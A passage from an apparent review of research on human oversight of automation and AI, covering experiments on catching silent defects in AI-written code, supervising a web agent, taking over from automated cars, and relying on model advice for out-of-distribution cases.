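More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but even the advanced group fixed only 57%, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. As with the recruiters, knowing the job helped people to correct a flawed AI.

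Instructions were less effective. Participants were told at the start of the study that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code, but one said afterwards that when both the tests and a trial run passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

#### After a failure comes to light

Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked beyond the compulsory tests about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. This resembles the first-failure effect, since many had just learned that code they had trusted was wrong. But they had also had more practice, and one participant reported suspecting a trap in the later tasks. Catch rates alone can't show whether participants' sensitivity improved or they only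 lowered their criterion.

A visible failure may have had a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention and that one success is enough to make it fade, but they call the evidence only suggestive because the 11 cases came from just six people.

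People who had not yet met a visible failure in that half of the study fixed 39% of silent defects. If a failure gave only a temporary boost, the rate should later have fallen back to about 39%, but it was 9%. Chance, or differences between the people in the two groups, may explain much of the gap.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Longer checking probably helps, but people who find a fault also have to spend time repairing it. That extra work may also explain why people rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect. Eye movements and pulse did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so the study offers no ready way to detect a lapse as it happens.

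#### What people notice about their own lapses

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Some had done so knowingly, because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Others recognised the lapse only afterwards. One said that when very busy, they might not realise they were doing it. Another said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

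Interviews like these can show that people sometimes recognise a lapse late, but not how often, because nobody can describe a lapse they never discovered. The experiment partly fills this gap because the researchers knew about every defect, including those that participants confidently handed over.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Someone watching an agent browse the web sees each step briefly and only once, whereas a programmer can run the code again. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people supervise such an agent on sites with dark patterns. These are designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data, that steer users into choices against their interests.

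Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, doing another eight. They could pause a recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern.

People avoided more dark patterns when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. Their avoidance rate rose for ten of the patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. For example, 80% avoided the pre-ticked box when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. But they reported noticing fewer dark patterns when supervising. They said they had noticed none after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

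The agent's own behaviour can explain much of this. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The outcome on those five depended on the supervisors. They avoided the pre-ticked box and a confusingly worded question about 80% of the time, a forced disclosure of data 50%, disguised information 33% and an unnecessary registration 25%. Each figure comes from roughly a dozen people or fewer, so one person changes it by about eight percentage points or more.

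Some supervisors also protected themselves without understanding the threat. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. An operator might likewise stop a system that is handling an OOD input without knowing what is wrong, but only if the system's behaviour looks odd.

The participants had no second task, yet several still missed what was on the page. They looked only at the product the agent had selected, or only at the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." In the 1993 control condition, watching was enough because the failures appeared on the display people were monitoring. On a website, the evidence of a bad choice may be in the options that the agent passed over. (The split screen showing the agent's plan beside its actions also divided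 people's attention; trials of such interfaces come later.)

### From planted faults to a change in the data

All of these researchers recorded how people responded to individual failures. None studied whether people noticed that a system had become worse in general, which is what an operator has to notice after a distribution shift. People can notice either one without the other. Someone may catch an error but treat it as a one-off, and a nurse who hears about an epidemic may doubt the sepsis score before seeing any mistakes.

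Faults are also frequent in these experiments. In the coding experiment, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. The ideal observer who caught only 0.7% of failures at a base rate of one in 1,000 would catch 74% at a base rate of one in three. People who meet failures every few minutes also have more reason to look for them than people who meet one a year. The 39% catch rate may therefore be higher than in most workplaces. The low stakes would have reduced the catch rate, however, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

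In the flight simulation, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. The variable automation got worse at times, which resembles a shift, but the people using it had experienced a change every ten minutes from the start. A nurse who has used the same sepsis model for three steady years is more like someone in the constant condition.

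The largest difference is that errors after a shift often share a cause, so the same kind of error recurs. Planted faults usually have little to do with one another, so a participant who misses the ignored refunds may still catch the merged classes. Recurring errors can be easier to notice, because a nurse who works out that the virus is raising the scores will know which other scores to doubt. They also provide the run of errors that a sequential test needs.

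But a shared cause can also make the same check fail repeatedly. Suppose an operator reviews five faulty outputs. If the faults are unrelated and the operator has a 39% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 92%. If all five have the same cause, and it is as hard to spot as the merged classes were, the operator has about an 8% chance of spotting it in each output. The chance of spotting it at least once is then 35% if each attempt is independent, but stays at 8% if an operator who misses the cause once will always miss it.

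## Experiments on situation awareness and taking back control

An operator who notices an error still has to work out what is happening and take over in time. People who have only been watching a task do this more slowly and less well than people who have been doing it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and study it by making automation fail in a simulator, then measuring what the operator knew at that moment and how well they recovered. Most of these experiments used ordinary automation rather than machine-learning models.

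### A stopped vehicle ahead

A driving example shows how each level of situation awareness can fail. A car steers and brakes by itself on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while the driver supervises. A vehicle 1.8 metres wide has stopped in the car's lane. It is unlike anything in the vision model's training data, so the car neither brakes nor sounds an alarm.

The driver's main clue is that the vehicle's image is growing. An object of width w at distance d has an apparent width of about w/d radians. If the car approaches at speed v, the image grows by about wv/d² radians per second. The table gives the results in degrees.

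| Distance | Time to impact | Apparent width | Growth per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 s | 0.34° | 0.03° |
| 150 m | 5 s | 0.69° | 0.14° |
| 75 m | 2.5 s | 1.4° | 0.55° |

Halving the distance doubles the size of the image but quadruples the rate at which it grows. From far away, the image grows so slowly that the stopped vehicle looks much like one travelling at the same speed as the car. Suppose the driver can see growth only above 0.17 degrees per second, a rate the image reaches at 135 metres. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 64 metres to stop. That leaves 71 metres, or 2.4 seconds, for the driver to understand the situation and get a foot on the brake.

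Perception fails if the driver is looking elsewhere. A two-second glance at a phone that begins at 135 metres leaves only 0.4 seconds to act. Understanding fails if the driver sees the vehicle but thinks it is moving, or assumes that the car has detected it and will brake as usual. Projection fails if the driver knows that the vehicle is stationary and the car is not braking, but misjudges how soon they must act. At 135 metres, the collision is 4.5 seconds away, but the driver must act within 2.4 seconds to avoid it.

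The psychologist Wickens makes a similar distinction in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. People who stop watching an automated process don't notice when it fails, while people who misunderstand what the automation is doing intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

A researcher who records only whether the driver intervened could count a crash as a success. Suppose a driver believes the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 0.37 metres per second squared, just enough to match that speed by the time they reach it. The vehicle is actually stationary, so the closing speed is three times what the driver thinks and the braking needed is nine times as strong. Unless the driver realises the mistake, the car slows only from about 108 to 102 km/h before it hits the vehicle.

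### Measuring what an operator knows

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the displays and question the operator. They might ask a driver how far away the nearest vehicle is (perception), whether the gap to it is safe (understanding) and where it will be in five seconds (projection). They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

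SAGAT tests what people can remember, so it may underrate an operator who knows where to look something up. The interruptions can also disturb the task or hint at what to watch for, and researchers cannot freeze traffic on a real motorway. A more serious limitation for OOD inputs is that researchers choose the questions. Endsley, who studies situation awareness, describes the out-of-the-loop problem as difficulty in keeping track of both the automation and the system it controls. A driver could answer every question about the traffic correctly without realising that the car had failed to recognise the vehicle ahead.

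Self-ratings, in which operators score their own awareness, are quicker and need no interruption, but people can't report what they have failed to notice. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, cites research in which drivers of partly automated cars did more and more other things at the wheel, yet reported that the automation made them focus more on the road. Trust ratings can't replace observing behaviour either. According to Wickens, how much people say they trust automation often correlates only weakly with how much they depend on it.

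Eye tracking runs continuously and doesn't rely on memory, but it records where people look, not what they understand. In two studies of nuclear control rooms, researchers compared an eye-tracking score with operators' answers to questions asked during freezes. The correlation was about 0.5 in magnitude, so each measure accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Analysing the gaze data by hand also took so much work that the researchers looked for another method.

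### What people lose when a program decides

Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an early test in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions at five levels of automation, using an expert system, a program that recommends a choice by applying stored rules. At the first level, people decided without the program. At the second, it gave advice. At the third, it carried out its choice if the person agreed, and at the fourth, it did so unless the person objected. At the fifth, it decided alone. Then the program failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

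Situation awareness was lower with more automation, and people with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, people knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Workload did not differ significantly between the levels of automation, so overload doesn't explain the loss.

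If they are right, making an operator look at the display more often may not solve the problem. A nurse could read every vital sign on a chart without forming a view of the patient, because the sepsis score had already provided one.

Some research on professionals has found similar results. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews two studies of air traffic controllers who passively watched traffic. In one, the controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft in recorded traffic. In the other, they were slower to answer questions about the traffic and recalled less of it as the number of aircraft rose. However, a controller watching a recording knows that nothing depends on them, unlike someone supervising a live system.

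### When more automation makes failures worse

Software can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a hospital ward, it might collect vital signs, turn them into a sepsis score, recommend antibiotics and run the pump that delivers them. The degree of automation (DOA) is higher when software does later stages, or does more of the work within a stage.

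In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the highest trees fall hardest. According to slides from NASA, the harm should be greatest at the first failure.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which three members of the group published with another colleague. For each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

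| Outcome | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of more automation in routine operation is well supported, but the evidence that it worsens performance when the automation fails is weaker. Five of the nine studies found worse performance during failures with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found the opposite. The average effect was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.06.

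*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, used a dynamic control task. Awareness tended to rise rather than fall with automation (0.60), and performance after a failure barely changed (0.03).

The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six studies that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. This may be because people who still have to choose an action must keep thinking about the situation. If so, a nurse who receives a score and decides what to do would cope better with an error than a nurse who only has to confirm an order for antibiotics.

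The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for individual studies show that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The method also ignored effect sizes. An extra second and an extra minute of recovery time would both have counted as "worse" if the difference was statistically significant, while a large difference in a small study could have counted as no difference. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a hospital can't use the figure to estimate how many more patients would come to harm.

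### A contrary result from a nuclear control room

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three people worked through operating procedures with four degrees of software support, the lowest being none.

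The crews began each scenario by testing the plant's pressure relief system. One valve stuck open, and the software could not continue because a condition for the next step was not met. Later, a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown brought the same valve back into use. The crews then had to close another valve to limit the loss of coolant.

More automation did not significantly affect how well crews handled the fault. It also did not reduce their workload, although the lumberjack model predicts that it should. Situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

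In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the software. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that disappears or gives wrong advice, and an assistant that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve. Software that cannot continue has arguably failed as far as its users are concerned, but this software did not give the crews a plausible wrong instruction, which is the danger when a model receives an OOD input. The result therefore provides little evidence about silent failures.

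They also questioned how the researchers measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight measurements from the plant, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and may have learned its importance years earlier. In the driving example, this would be like asking the driver afterwards whether the distance to the vehicle ahead had been important.

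Another objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports. The crews said they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, in line with the model. Self-ratings can miss real lapses, as noted above, and these ratings might also reflect unfamiliarity with new software. Even so, they show that experienced operators felt a drawback that the performance measures did not detect.

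One remaining objection was that, with eight crews, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more between two degrees of automation. The other was that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to address the objection about the study's size, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect in their simulator less likely, but more data of the same kind can't address the objection that the software never gave wrong advice.

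Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, so laboratory results cannot predict performance in complex ones. That is a reason to doubt predictions based on students doing computer tasks, but by the same reasoning, results from a stuck-valve scenario in one kind of power plant are a poor guide to hospitals or motorways. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. Settling it would require an experiment in which professionals use automation that gives wrong output with high confidence, comparing how well they recover at several degrees of automation.

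### Taking over a car

In many driving experiments, a warning signals the driver to take over from the automation, and researchers record how long the driver takes to touch the wheel or press a pedal. A driver can do either before understanding why the takeover is needed, so a fast reaction does not necessarily mean a safe takeover.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second asks its driver to take over 300 metres before a stopped vehicle. The driver needs two seconds to get their hands on the wheel, which leaves 240 metres. They need another three seconds to understand the scene, which leaves 150 metres, still plenty of room to stop. A study that recorded only the first two seconds would miss more than half of the time the driver needed.

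Without a request, the driver also has to discover that something is wrong. If they notice the growing image at 135 metres and need three seconds to understand it, they begin braking with 45 metres left. Even with their hands already on the wheel, they hit the vehicle at about 59 km/h. When the car fails to recognise an OOD input as unfamiliar, the driver has to take over without a request in this way. Experiments that include a warning may therefore overestimate how well drivers handle silent failures.

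Drivers need to be watching the road at the critical moment, but the evidence on whether they are is inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, carried out a meta-analysis because some earlier studies of partial automation found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not. The studies also disagreed about mental workload, with some finding a poor level and others finding about the same level as in manual driving. Even a normal workload doesn't show that drivers are ready to take over, because they may still be thinking about the wrong thing.

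The kind of activity also matters. A driver using a handheld phone has to look up and put it down before taking back control. A conversation leaves the eyes and hands free but can still distract the driver from noticing that the gap ahead is closing. A researcher who measured only how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel might wrongly conclude that conversation was harmless.

#### Taking over before anything goes wrong

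Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer and brake but require constant supervision. Many said they took over when they expected the car to fail, for example in bad weather or on roads with missing lane markings, without waiting for an error or a takeover request.

New software releases were another reason. Some drivers used a new version briefly to test its limits, or stopped using the system for a time. An update can change how a car behaves on a familiar road, so experience with the old version may no longer be a reliable guide.

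The interviews don't show whether these takeovers were necessary, because a driver who takes over early never finds out what the car would have done. Some drivers may have overridden correct behaviour. Drivers also complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no apparent reason. A driver used to this might mistake justified braking for phantom braking and wrongly press the accelerator.

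Like the interviews with AI users described earlier, these interviews can't show how often people missed a danger. Nordhoff found the participants through online communities, and 91% were men, so the participants may be more interested in the technology than most drivers. The published counts of each reason for taking over come from pairs of keywords that occurred close together in the transcripts, so they measure how often people talked about a reason rather than how often it made them take over on the road.

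### Mind wandering as a possible cause

People who are looking at the road may be thinking about something else. Gouraud and colleagues propose that such mind wandering helps cause the out-of-the-loop problem. In the studies they review, people spent between 24% and 60% of their time on thoughts unrelated to the task.

The most direct evidence cited on automation comes from a study of pilots in a flight simulator. While the pilots handled the approach to landing, researchers asked them at set times what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters when they were not interacting with the system. They could have used that time to plan the rest of the flight, but tended not to.

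Mind wandering could affect both perception and understanding. People whose minds wander react less to events around them and understand less of what they read. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory in which these effects reinforce each other. Someone who takes in less understands the situation less well, which makes the task less engaging, so their attention drifts further. In the driving example, the driver might see the vehicle ahead but not notice that the gap is closing, and so have no reason to look more carefully.

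The pilot study supports a link between automation and mind wandering, but it does not show that mind wandering causes slow or wrong takeovers. Much of the remaining argument rests on similarities between mind wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem, such as slower reactions and poorer understanding. A dull task could produce both without either causing the other. Gouraud and colleagues also say it is unsettled whether people let their minds wander because they trust the automation, or become complacent because their minds have wandered.

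Asking people about their thoughts interrupts them, and they are not always aware that their minds have wandered. A stronger test would give people the same unannounced failure at random moments and check whether those whose minds had been wandering took over later or made worse decisions.

Even a strong effect of mind wandering would explain only some missed failures. Suppose an operator's mind wanders 30% of the time, and they catch 60% of failures then and 90% when attentive. They would miss 19% of failures overall, and would still miss 10% if their mind never wandered.

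## Experiments with AI advice on cases unlike the training data

Some researchers have tested how people use a model's advice on out-of-distribution cases. They leave one kind of case out of the training data, then ask people to make decisions with the model's help on both that kind and the kinds the model was trained on. Because the researchers know which cases are out-of-distribution and what the right answers are, they can check whether people follow the model less where it is less reliable.

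### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, describe their study as the first to include distribution shift in an experiment on how people make decisions with AI. The study used three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both, they read the defendant's age, criminal record and a few other details. In the third, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

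The researchers trained simple linear models on defendants aged at least 25 for the pretrial task and at least 26 for the reoffending task, and on biographies of at least 281 characters for the third task. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore OOD. The researchers chose the cut-offs that reduced the models' accuracy most, so the results apply to shifts that are fairly damaging to accuracy. The table compares each model with people who worked without it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the two defendant tasks and 20% in the biography task.

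| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, OOD cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, OOD cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking pretrial terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the pretrial task, someone who realised that the model was unreliable for young defendants and ignored it would have gained less than one percentage point in accuracy, because people were almost as inaccurate as the model. In the profession task, the model's accuracy fell on the unfamiliar biographies but was still eight points higher than people's, so overriding it would usually have been a mistake.

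For each task, 1,296 people recruited online each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. They were split into six groups of 216. Three groups saw the model's prediction for every case, two saw its predictions and explanations only on practice cases, and one never saw the model.

In the two tasks about defendants, people's answers matched the model's about ten percentage points less often for young defendants than for older ones. Their answers also matched its wrong predictions less often, although this result was less consistent in the reoffending task. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher for the unfamiliar biographies, but the difference was usually within two points and was statistically significant in only one group.

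Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. That would be good news for human oversight, but the result has a simpler explanation.

### Agreement without reliance

In the pretrial task, agreement with the model also fell for young defendants in the group that never saw the model. These people could not have been relying on it or deciding to distrust it.

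Some of this drop in agreement would happen whenever the model and people both become less accurate. If their errors were unrelated, then at the accuracies in the table they would give the same answer for 54% of the older defendants and 51% of the young ones. That accounts for about three of the ten points. The rest may have arisen because people had opinions about young defendants, while the model had learned only from older ones.

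A better way to measure reliance is to compare, on the same kind of case, people who saw the predictions with people who did not. For young defendants in the pretrial task, people who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than people who had not. The advice therefore led them to repeat some of the model's mistakes on these OOD cases. It must also have led them to some correct answers, because overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

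People who saw the predictions were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Only one of the three groups in each task agreed significantly more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones when the defendant was young, and none did when the defendant was older. In the pretrial task, people shown the predictions agreed less often with correct ones when the defendant was young. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter criterion for accepting advice than a large gain in sensitivity.

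People were much better at judging advice about professions. They agreed with the model about 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and in some groups the gap reached 30 to 40 points on the unfamiliar biographies. They agreed with the model more on those biographies mainly because they accepted more of its correct predictions.

Three of the groups could also explore the model, for example by changing a defendant's age and seeing how the prediction changed. Exploring the model did not make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions than people with fixed explanations. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people who could explore the model throughout found its help more useful. Staff could therefore tell their organisation that such a tool helped them even if it had not improved their decisions.

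### When people lean on the model more

Chiang and Yin reported the opposite pattern in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), a study of reliance under covariate shift. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues call this surprising, but it could happen in several ways.

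One possibility is that people did not know what the training data contained. Without that knowledge, an unusual case gives an operator little reason to doubt the model. A nurse who knows that a model's developers used only adult records can question a child's score immediately, without waiting for evidence of errors. The procedure Liu and colleagues describe did not include telling participants that the model had learned nothing about young adults. It therefore tests whether people notice a shift unprompted, and provides little evidence of how well an informed operator would do.

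People deciding whether to accept a model's advice may rely more on intuition than on how unusual the case is. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud as they worked. The participants tended to disagree with the model when its explanation contradicted their common sense. One rejected a prediction because the model treated a drug offence, which the participant considered "a minor offense", as a warning sign. Another asked why a violent offence made the model expect good behaviour. Both objected to general rules the model had learned, which could be right or wrong for familiar and unfamiliar defendants alike. People who judge advice this way will catch a failure caused by a shift only if it also contradicts their intuition.

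People can also sense their own uncertainty more easily than the model's. Suppose an operator believes that a model is right 80% of the time. On familiar cases, the operator is 85% sure of their own answer and keeps it. On unfamiliar cases, they are only 65% sure, so they switch to the model's answer. If the model's accuracy on those cases has fallen to 55%, they have replaced an answer that had a 65% chance of being right with one that has a 55% chance. They noticed that the case was harder for them, but didn't allow for it being harder for the model too. This would lead people to rely on the model more where it is worse, as Chiang and Yin found.

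In the profession task, people working alone were five points more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies left people unsure, so they turned to the model. Longer text may have made people confident enough to reject correct advice without making them more accurate.

Feedback could correct such mistakes, but it has to include unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues revealed the true answer only during practice, on at most six examples. An operator who gets feedback only on familiar cases may learn that the model is usually right and wrongly apply that lesson to unfamiliar ones. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that people often need advice on data from unknown distributions, where earlier estimates of a model's performance may no longer hold.

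These explanations also suggest that operators are most tempted to follow a model when a case is unfamiliar to them as well as unlike the model's training data. When a model trained on adults assesses a child, a children's nurse has relevant experience and so a sound basis for disagreeing. But neither the nurse's experience nor the model's training data covers a patient with a new virus.

However, operators are sometimes right to rely more on a model in OOD cases. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% and the operator's falls from 85% to 60%, the operator should follow the model more than before. To decide whether people relied on a model too much, researchers have to compare its accuracy with what the same people could have achieved alone.

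### Judging a model by whether it agrees

An operator who receives no feedback still has to form an opinion of the model. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this by noticing how often the model agrees with them when they feel sure. They did not use OOD cases, but an operator often has to judge a model this way after a shift, when outcomes arrive late or never.

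Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The researchers could then distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement by counting how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it.

In the first experiment, 301 people each made 30 predictions. For the first 20, Lu and Yin chose cases on which most people in an earlier study had given the same answer with high confidence. The majority had been right on 14 of these cases and wrong on six. One group worked with a model that always gave the majority answer. Another had a model that was right on those six cases but wrong on six others, and a third had a model that agreed with the majority more often than the second model but less often than the first.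 All three models were right 70% of the time, and nobody received feedback.

The final ten predictions were the same for everyone. People whose model had usually agreed with them were more likely to switch to its answers than people whose model had usually disagreed. They also considered it more accurate, competent and reliable, although it had shared their mistakes and a model that disagreed could have corrected them. As a result, they agreed more often with its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

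This method can give very inaccurate estimates. Suppose people assume that they are right on 90% of the cases where they feel sure, and that the model's errors are unrelated to their own. If the model's accuracy is m, they should expect it to agree with them in 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) of those cases. The actual rates of agreement in the three groups were 45%, 67% and 90%, so people reasoning this way would estimate the models' accuracy at about 43%, 72% and 100%, although all three models were right 70% of the time.

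Agreement can therefore hide a distribution shift. In the example of the new virus, a nurse and a sepsis model may both have learned that fever with fast breathing suggests a bacterial infection. They will keep agreeing after that stops being true, and each agreement will seem to confirm that the model works. A nurse who has treated the virus elsewhere would start to disagree with the model and might become suspicious.

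#### When people know the overall accuracy

The second experiment, with 466 people, followed the same procedure except that participants learned the model's accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. People relied more on the 80% model, but Lu and Yin no longer found an overall effect of earlier agreement.

A published accuracy figure might therefore stop people from using disagreement as a clue. That would be useful while the figure was correct, because agreement was a poor guide in the first experiment. But after a shift, an outdated figure could lead an operator to dismiss a growing number of disagreements. The evidence for this is limited, because the first experiment found a clear difference only between models designed to agree with the majority on 40% and 100% of cases. The second compared 50% with 80%, so it may have missed a smaller effect of agreement.

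#### Which disagreements count

In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. They recruited 402 people and analysed the 308 whose overall levels of agreement were comparable. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it. It made no detectable difference if they had felt unsure about most of the cases where they agreed.

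Lu and Yin suggest that when people feel sure of their own answer and the model disagrees, they take this as a sign that the model has made an obvious mistake. An operator who feels sure about few cases has fewer chances to spot such mistakes, which could make a shift away from the training data harder to notice when the new cases are unfamiliar to the operator too.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. After a distribution shift, overconfident operators' reluctance to follow the AI might partly protect them. But a confident answer to an OOD input may lead operators to put less effort into a case that needs close attention.

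### Correcting every prediction by the same amount

Many models produce a number, such as a demand forecast, instead of a yes or no, so an operator can accept part of the advice and correct the rest. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people make these corrections. They call cases that resemble the training data "inliers" and cases that do not "outliers". They hypothesised that people correct predictions for inliers and outliers by amounts that are too similar.

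Suppose a model trained on adults predicts how many hours patients will stay in hospital. Its predictions are right for adults but 10 hours too low for children. A nurse who has noticed that the predictions are sometimes too low might add 5 hours to all of them. Every prediction would then be wrong by 5 hours, too high for adults and too low for children.

If the ward treats equal numbers of adults and children, these errors cancel out, so a manager who checked only the average error would find nothing wrong. The nurse has learned that the model has a problem, but not which patients it affects.

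In an online experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers made predictions 143% to 176% further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind. People could therefore adjust to a model's errors much better when the same kind of error applied throughout.

This is a particular problem at the start of a shift, when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. Staff on a children's ward using the hospital model could learn to add ten hours every time, but staff in an emergency department that treats everyone would have to decide which patients needed the correction.

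#### Telling people which cases are unfamiliar

In a second experiment, the researchers tested two simple messages. A warning told participants when a case's values made it an outlier, and an endorsement told them when the values made it an inlier. Warnings reduced the average distance from the optimal prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%.

In the hospital example, a 49% reduction would bring the error down from 5 hours to about 2.5. The nurse might add 2.5 hours for adults and 7.5 for children. The two messages also seem to have partly separate effects. If each had independently removed its own percentage of the error, together they would have removed 53%, which is close to the actual result. An organisation that only issues warnings may therefore miss some of the benefit of telling people when they can leave a prediction alone.

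A good deal of error probably remained. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of cases would still be 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

Borderline cases are a harder test because a warning can lead people to overcorrect. Suppose the model's training data began at age 18 and a 17-year-old arrives, for whom the prediction is only one hour too low. A nurse who adds five hours to every prediction would be off by four hours, while one who sees a warning and adds the full ten would be off by nine. In their third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested such "fringeliers", whose values lay just outside the range of the training data, and reported that the messages still helped.

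The experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements* show that many people can use information about how unfamiliar a case is when they receive it, so a lack of that information plausibly explains at least some of the poor adjustments. But somebody has to produce the warnings, and a check that compares each value with its range in the training data would miss a new combination of ordinary values.

A score that varies with unfamiliarity is another option. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which people saw health predictions with a confidence score based on how far the data had shifted. They trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to make a medical decision based on them. Reduced trust helps only if the model is actually wrong, however. (Later trials compare other kinds of warning and training.)

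### Choosing in advance where to trust a model

People can decide beforehand which cases to give to a model, instead of judging each prediction as it appears. Lai and colleagues call this "conditional delegation" and tested it with 240 people who acted as moderators of online comments. Each participant searched a set of comments, looked at how a model had classified them, and chose keywords for which its judgements seemed reliable. The model could then report a comment as toxic only if the comment contained one of those keywords.

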